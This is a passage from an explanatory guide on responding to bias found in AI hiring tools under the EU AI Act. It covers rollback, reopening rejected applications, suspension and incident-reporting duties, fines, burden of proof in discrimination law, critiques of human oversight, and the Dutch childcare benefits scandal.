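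The same comparison is also useful when nobody has retrained the tool on recruiters' decisions. CERRE gives the examples of a vendor replacing the underlying language model and an HR department changing the scoring weights or the cut-off. Either change can affect which groups the tool favours.

#### Keep the means to roll back

AESIA advises providers to keep copies of models and data, along with tools for restoring them after a failure. For a hiring tool, a usable backup includes the earlier model, its cut-off score, its settings and the version of any outside language model. The provider should practise restoring it, because a supplier may have withdrawn a component that the old version needs.

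Biased decisions that people made while using the new model stay in the data after the provider restores the old model. The provider should use the model version recorded with each decision to find those made with the new model and keep them out of training until someone has checked them. Otherwise, the next retraining could bring the same bias back.

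## Acting on what an audit finds, and who answers for it

Restoring an earlier model corrects future recommendations, but applicants rejected partly because of the biased version still have no interview. An employer that finds bias therefore also has to reopen past decisions and work out whom to tell. The right steps depend on whether the audit found bias in the system, in one reviewer or in most reviewers.

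| Finding | First step | Whom to inform | Decisions to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is biased | Save a copy of the model's outputs and logs, then stop using its recommendations | The provider and the supervisory authority | Rejections that reviewers confirmed while the biased version was in use |
| One reviewer is biased | Take the reviewer off live decisions and test again on new files | The reviewer, workers' representatives where an agreement requires it, and the provider if the tool learns from the decisions | Everything that reviewer decided |
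| Most reviewers are biased | Hold back all rejections and look for a shared cause | The provider, workers' representatives and probably the authority | All rejections since the cause arose |

The AI Act prescribes only some of the notices and the suspension. The other steps are good practice.

### Correcting the cause and reopening decisions

If the system is biased, the employer should save the evidence before anyone fixes the fault, because once the provider patches the model, it may be impossible to establish what went wrong. In the meantime, recruiters can work without the system's recommendations. This is fairer only if they are less biased on their own, which a good audit will already have measured.

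In the worked example, recruiters confirmed 646 of the tool's 680 rejections of women. Re-reading those files at five minutes each would take about 54 hours. A panel that received only women's files would know the applicants' gender, so the employer should mix in the 540 confirmed rejections of men. That brings the total to 99 hours. An employer with less time could start with the files closest to the cut-off score, although a badly biased tool may have put good candidates far below it.

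A gap in one reviewer's figures needs more checking before anyone acts on it. Moving the reviewer to other work during the check is easier to undo than a disciplinary charge. If 20 recruiters share 2,000 applications equally, a colleague can re-read all 100 of one recruiter's applications, not only the overrides, in about eight hours.

When most reviewers show the same bias, a shared instruction or screen is a likely cause, though a prejudice they share could also explain it. If the guidance includes an instruction to distrust career breaks, rewriting it will probably reduce the bias more than retraining 20 recruiters. While the employer investigates, it should not let the tool decide alone, because that would depart from the provider's oversight measures and bring the decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A panel from outside the team can decide urgent cases.

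When an employer reopens a rejected applicant's file months later, it can rarely offer the original job because someone else has it. It can instead offer an interview for a similar vacancy, or compensation. The AI Act does not require the employer to tell rejected applicants that an audit found bias, but if it doesn't, they are left to find out through a complaint or a lawsuit.

### When the employer must report or suspend

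Article 26(5) requires a deployer to monitor the system and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. The duty to suspend use has a higher threshold, which is met when the deployer has reason to consider that using the system "in accordance with the instructions" may make it present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then stop using the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises the Act. In the European Commission's copy of the article, banks and other regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

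The duty to suspend refers to use that follows the instructions, which matters when the fault lies in the human review. If a recruiter ignores the instructions and favours men, that does not show that following them is risky, so the duty, as worded, does not arise. If a whole team follows the provider's oversight instructions and still discriminates, the duty probably does arise, because those instructions are part of how the provider meant people to use the system. If the team followed the employer's own rules, contrary to the provider's, the employer is already in breach of Article 26(1) and has to correct those rules.

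Serious incidents have a separate procedure. Article 3(49), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. One of these, in point (c), is the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. Discrimination law contains such obligations. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example.

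A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days to make the report, counted from when it learned of the incident or, where relevant, from when the deployer did. A deployer that can't reach the provider must make this report itself. The provider must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

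The limit falls to two days for a "widespread infringement", a term from the Act that the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance. One form is the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. A biased hiring tool that its provider runs for customers across Europe could fit this description.

A recruiter's involvement does not by itself break the causal link between the system and the harm. According to the US law firm Jones Walker, the draft guidance stresses indirect causation and gives the example of a patient harmed through a doctor's later decision. By the same reasoning, the system indirectly causes harm when a recruiter accepts its biased recommendation. It does not when a recruiter overrides a fair recommendation out of prejudice, unless the screen or an explanation from the tool encouraged the override.

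| Duty | Biased system | One biased reviewer | Most reviewers biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass information to the provider | Yes | If it bears on the system, for instance through retraining | Yes |
| Suspend use and inform the authority | Yes, if there is reason to see a risk | No, on the wording | Probably, if they followed the provider's instructions |
| Report a serious incident | Yes, if the system led to a breach | Only if the system contributed | Only if the system contributed |
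| Explain the decision to the applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No court has ruled on these readings. It is also unclear when an employer becomes "aware" of an infringement, since an audit can find a statistical gap but only a court can settle whether that gap is unlawful. Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, so the cautious course is to send one once a second test has confirmed the gap and nobody can justify it.

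The July amendment did not postpone the duty to report serious incidents in Article 73, but, as with Article 86, it is doubtful whether the duty covers hiring tools before December 2027. The exemption for older, unchanged systems in Article 111(2) refers to the whole Regulation, so it may remove both duties for those systems. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for reporting serious incidents, which ran until November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The final guidance had still not been issued around late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

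### What the employer must explain to an applicant

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies whether or not anyone made a mistake. It covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of the system, and it is unclear whether that includes adverse overrides. If the tool recommended an interview and a recruiter rejected the applicant anyway, the employer could argue that it decided against the output and owes no explanation. The better view is that the decision was still based on the output, because the recruiter took it into account before departing from it. Otherwise the people most likely to have suffered from a reviewer's bias would have no right to learn how the decision was made.

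An honest explanation in that case would state that the tool recommended an interview, that a recruiter disagreed, and why. "We use software to support our recruiters" leaves out the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR gives people information about the logic behind solely automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most where a person took part in the decision.

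### Who checks, and what the fines are

Nobody outside the company has to check a hiring tool before its release, since providers of most Annex III systems assess conformity themselves. According to recital 43 of the European Union's amendment, biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list for which outside assessment bodies may be involved. The Act requires no outside audit of a deployer's reviewers at any time. Unless an employer commissions one, the first outsider to examine its reviewers may be an official responding to a complaint.

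Market surveillance authorities can demand documents and inspect premises, including those of deployers. Providers must give them full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data. An authority that finds a breach can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Under Article 82, it can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, so a valid conformity assessment does not prevent the authority from acting.

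Different authorities may supervise the company that builds a hiring tool and the employer that uses it. If the company builds the tool on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the company, while the national authority still supervises the employer. The financial authority normally supervises a bank's credit model. Several countries had not yet appointed authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress around late July 2026.

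Equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment and support victims of discrimination, can obtain files under Article 77. Since the amendment, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must request the files from the provider or employer where necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system, though this would not necessarily involve the recruiters. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question an employer directly. Two EU directives from 2024 required member states to strengthen these bodies' powers of inquiry and litigation by June 2026.

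Anyone, including a recruiter, can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements, including a reviewer who reports one after a manager has dismissed their warning about bias.

Breaches of Article 26 can cost a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure is the limit for small and medium-sized enterprises, and for larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in turnover. A company with €1 billion in turnover risks up to €30 million, and one with €20 million risks up to €600,000. The same maximum applies to a provider whose design does not meet Article 14. Giving an authority misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so an employer should check its records before it writes that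 "a recruiter reviews every application".

The Act does not list breaches of Article 73 or 86 among those that carry these maximum fines, so national law generally determines the penalty. Authorities setting a fine must consider how they learned of the breach, how far the company cooperated and what it did to reduce the harm. An employer that reported its own finding and reopened the files is in a better position on all three.

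### How the burden of proof shifts

Fines go into public funds, so applicants who want compensation usually have to rely on discrimination law. That law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination.

Applicants have difficulty getting the facts. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected software engineer wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else, and on what criteria. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could consider a refusal to give any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under an opaque pay system, and the Court required the employer to prove that the system was fair. A rejected applicant with comparable figures could make a similar argument about an opaque hiring tool.

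An employer's own audit can supply those figures. In the worked example, recruiters invited 50 fewer women than they would have if they had treated both groups alike, which might well be enough to shift the burden of proof. The employer would then have to justify its decisions from the files. A policy document describing careful review would not help it do that, but reasons written down on the day of each decision would.

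The employer can't defend itself by blaming the recruiter or pointing to good training. In *Dekker* (1990) and *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court held that liability for sex discrimination in recruitment must not depend on fault. *Draehmpaehl* is also relevant when an employer reopens decisions, because it allows national law to limit compensation for applicants who would not have got the job even without the discrimination, but still requires some compensation for the unfair procedure.

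### An evidence file that an outsider can test

An employer that believes its oversight works should be able to give someone else a file with the information they would need to show that it doesn't. The Act doesn't prescribe such a file, but a useful one would contain the following.

| Contents | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The claim in measurable terms, such as "reviewers catch 70% of wrongful rejections, equally for men and women" | Whether any result could have contradicted it |
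| Volumes, reviewer hours, screen designs and written grounds for overrides | Whether reviewers had time to read the files |
| Seeded error tests, with every answer and the answer key | Whether the scores are correct, overall and by group |
| Decision records, including agreements with the tool | Whether the written reasons match the applications |
| Selection rates by group for the tool alone, reviewers alone and both together | Whether review made outcomes more or less equal |
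| The source of the group data and the share missing | Whether missing answers could reverse the result |
| Changes to the model, instructions and review team | Whether the tests still describe the current arrangement |
| Failed tests, complaints, overrides that managers reversed, and the employer's response | Whether the employer acted on bad news, and how fast |

The outsider should choose the sample of decisions, because an employer could select only good ones. If none of 60 randomly chosen records gives a reason that contradicts the application, the outsider can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all records do. Three contradictions in 60 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%, so the outsider would need to read more records.

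The file should not include special category data. Instead, the outsider can watch the employer's auditor rerun the group comparison and receive only the totals. An empty section on failures is a warning sign, since any real review team sometimes performs poorly.

### Whether oversight rules shift the blame

Some critics think that requirements for human oversight are harmful as well as unproven. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to perform the functions these policies assign to them. In his view, the policies also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms", because an agency can adopt a poor system, point to the official who checks it, and avoid responsibility for the harm.

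That responsibility may instead fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

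A recruiter with 41 seconds per file could easily end up in that position. The AI Act imposes its duties and fines on organisations, but it can't stop an employer from dismissing the recruiter whose code appears in the log. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews expects that when a system causes harm, it will matter how closely a person followed the provider's instructions. Investigators should therefore establish what time, information and authority the reviewer had before they consider the reviewer's conduct.

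In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the language of oversight, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims that make a polluting product look clean. A control loop in robotics carries information to a person and instructions back to the machine, whereas in most decision systems nothing returns to the source. They advise readers to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has shown it. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

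That finding concerns performance, and a review step might still improve fairness while lowering accuracy. The objection to the word "loop" is also too broad, because a hiring tool that its provider retrains on recruiters' decisions does form a loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies have an incentive to claim human involvement, since GDPR protections against solely automated decisions stop applying once a person takes part. The *SCHUFA* judgment and Article 86 of the AI Act both narrow that gap in protection but don't close it.

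#### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes moving from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could deploy the system only with approval.

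The AI Act requires part of what Green proposes. A provider must assess its system before release, but it need not show that a particular employer's recruiters can catch the system's errors. Public bodies must describe their oversight in an impact assessment and notify the authority, which does not have to approve it. Green's proposal fits public agencies best, since private employers aren't accountable to voters, but a works council or supervisor could ask an employer for the same evidence.

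One objection is that a small employer can't afford to run trials with hundreds of test files, though a provider could spread the cost by running one trial for many small customers. Another is that refusing a tool leaves the decision to unaided recruiters, who may be no fairer and whom hardly anyone tests. Evidence before deployment is therefore most useful when it compares use of the tool with what the employer does now.

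#### Dignity, context and redress

Defenders of oversight reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight also brings accountability, because a system can't be liable, and empathy, because a person can consider circumstances missing from the system's data. In their example, a manager can offer more time to an employee whom software flags for poor performance after a bereavement leads to missed deadlines. Others add that having a case heard by someone who can understand it respects a person's dignity, and that a wronged applicant needs a person with the power to change the result.

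These reasons support some kinds of review much better than others. A recruiter who speaks to a rejected applicant and can reverse the decision offers context and redress, but one who confirms 800 rejections in a day offers neither, and the applicants probably don't know the recruiter exists. Elish's warning also applies to the argument from accountability, because the overseer who is held answerable may be the wrong person to blame. Corrêa and colleagues accept much of this, calling appointed overseers "the last and weakest link". They argue that the deployer, which decides what its overseers do, should define and test their tasks and answer for the result.

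### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known European example of failed oversight predates the AI Act. For years, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having misused childcare benefits. Many had to repay whole years of benefits because of small errors, and some lost their homes.

From 2013, a self-learning model gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, the officials received no information about why the model had scored an application as risky. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Group investigations by staff and a harsh reading of the repayment rules, neither of which required an algorithm, also did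 much of the damage.

Some people inside the administration objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote in a memo that the administration had acted reprehensibly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. She had the competence to recognise the problem but lacked the authority to stop it, and her superiors did not follow her advice.

In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data. The state began paying affected parents at least €30,000 each. The public prosecution service decided against a criminal investigation. Front-line officials were therefore not the main people blamed, although Elish's theory might lead one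 to expect that they would be. For years, the administration had blamed the parents, treating them as fraudsters.

The case also shows how statistics can shift the burden of proof. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, found that the administration had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than other parents. The Institute presumed discrimination on this basis, so in individual complaints the administration had to prove that it had treated the parent fairly.

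Under the AI Act, a tax administration that built such a model would be both provider and deployer, and would have to ensure that officials could interpret its scores. The exemption for earlier systems could delay these duties until August 2030. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide whether and to what extent authorities can fine a public body.
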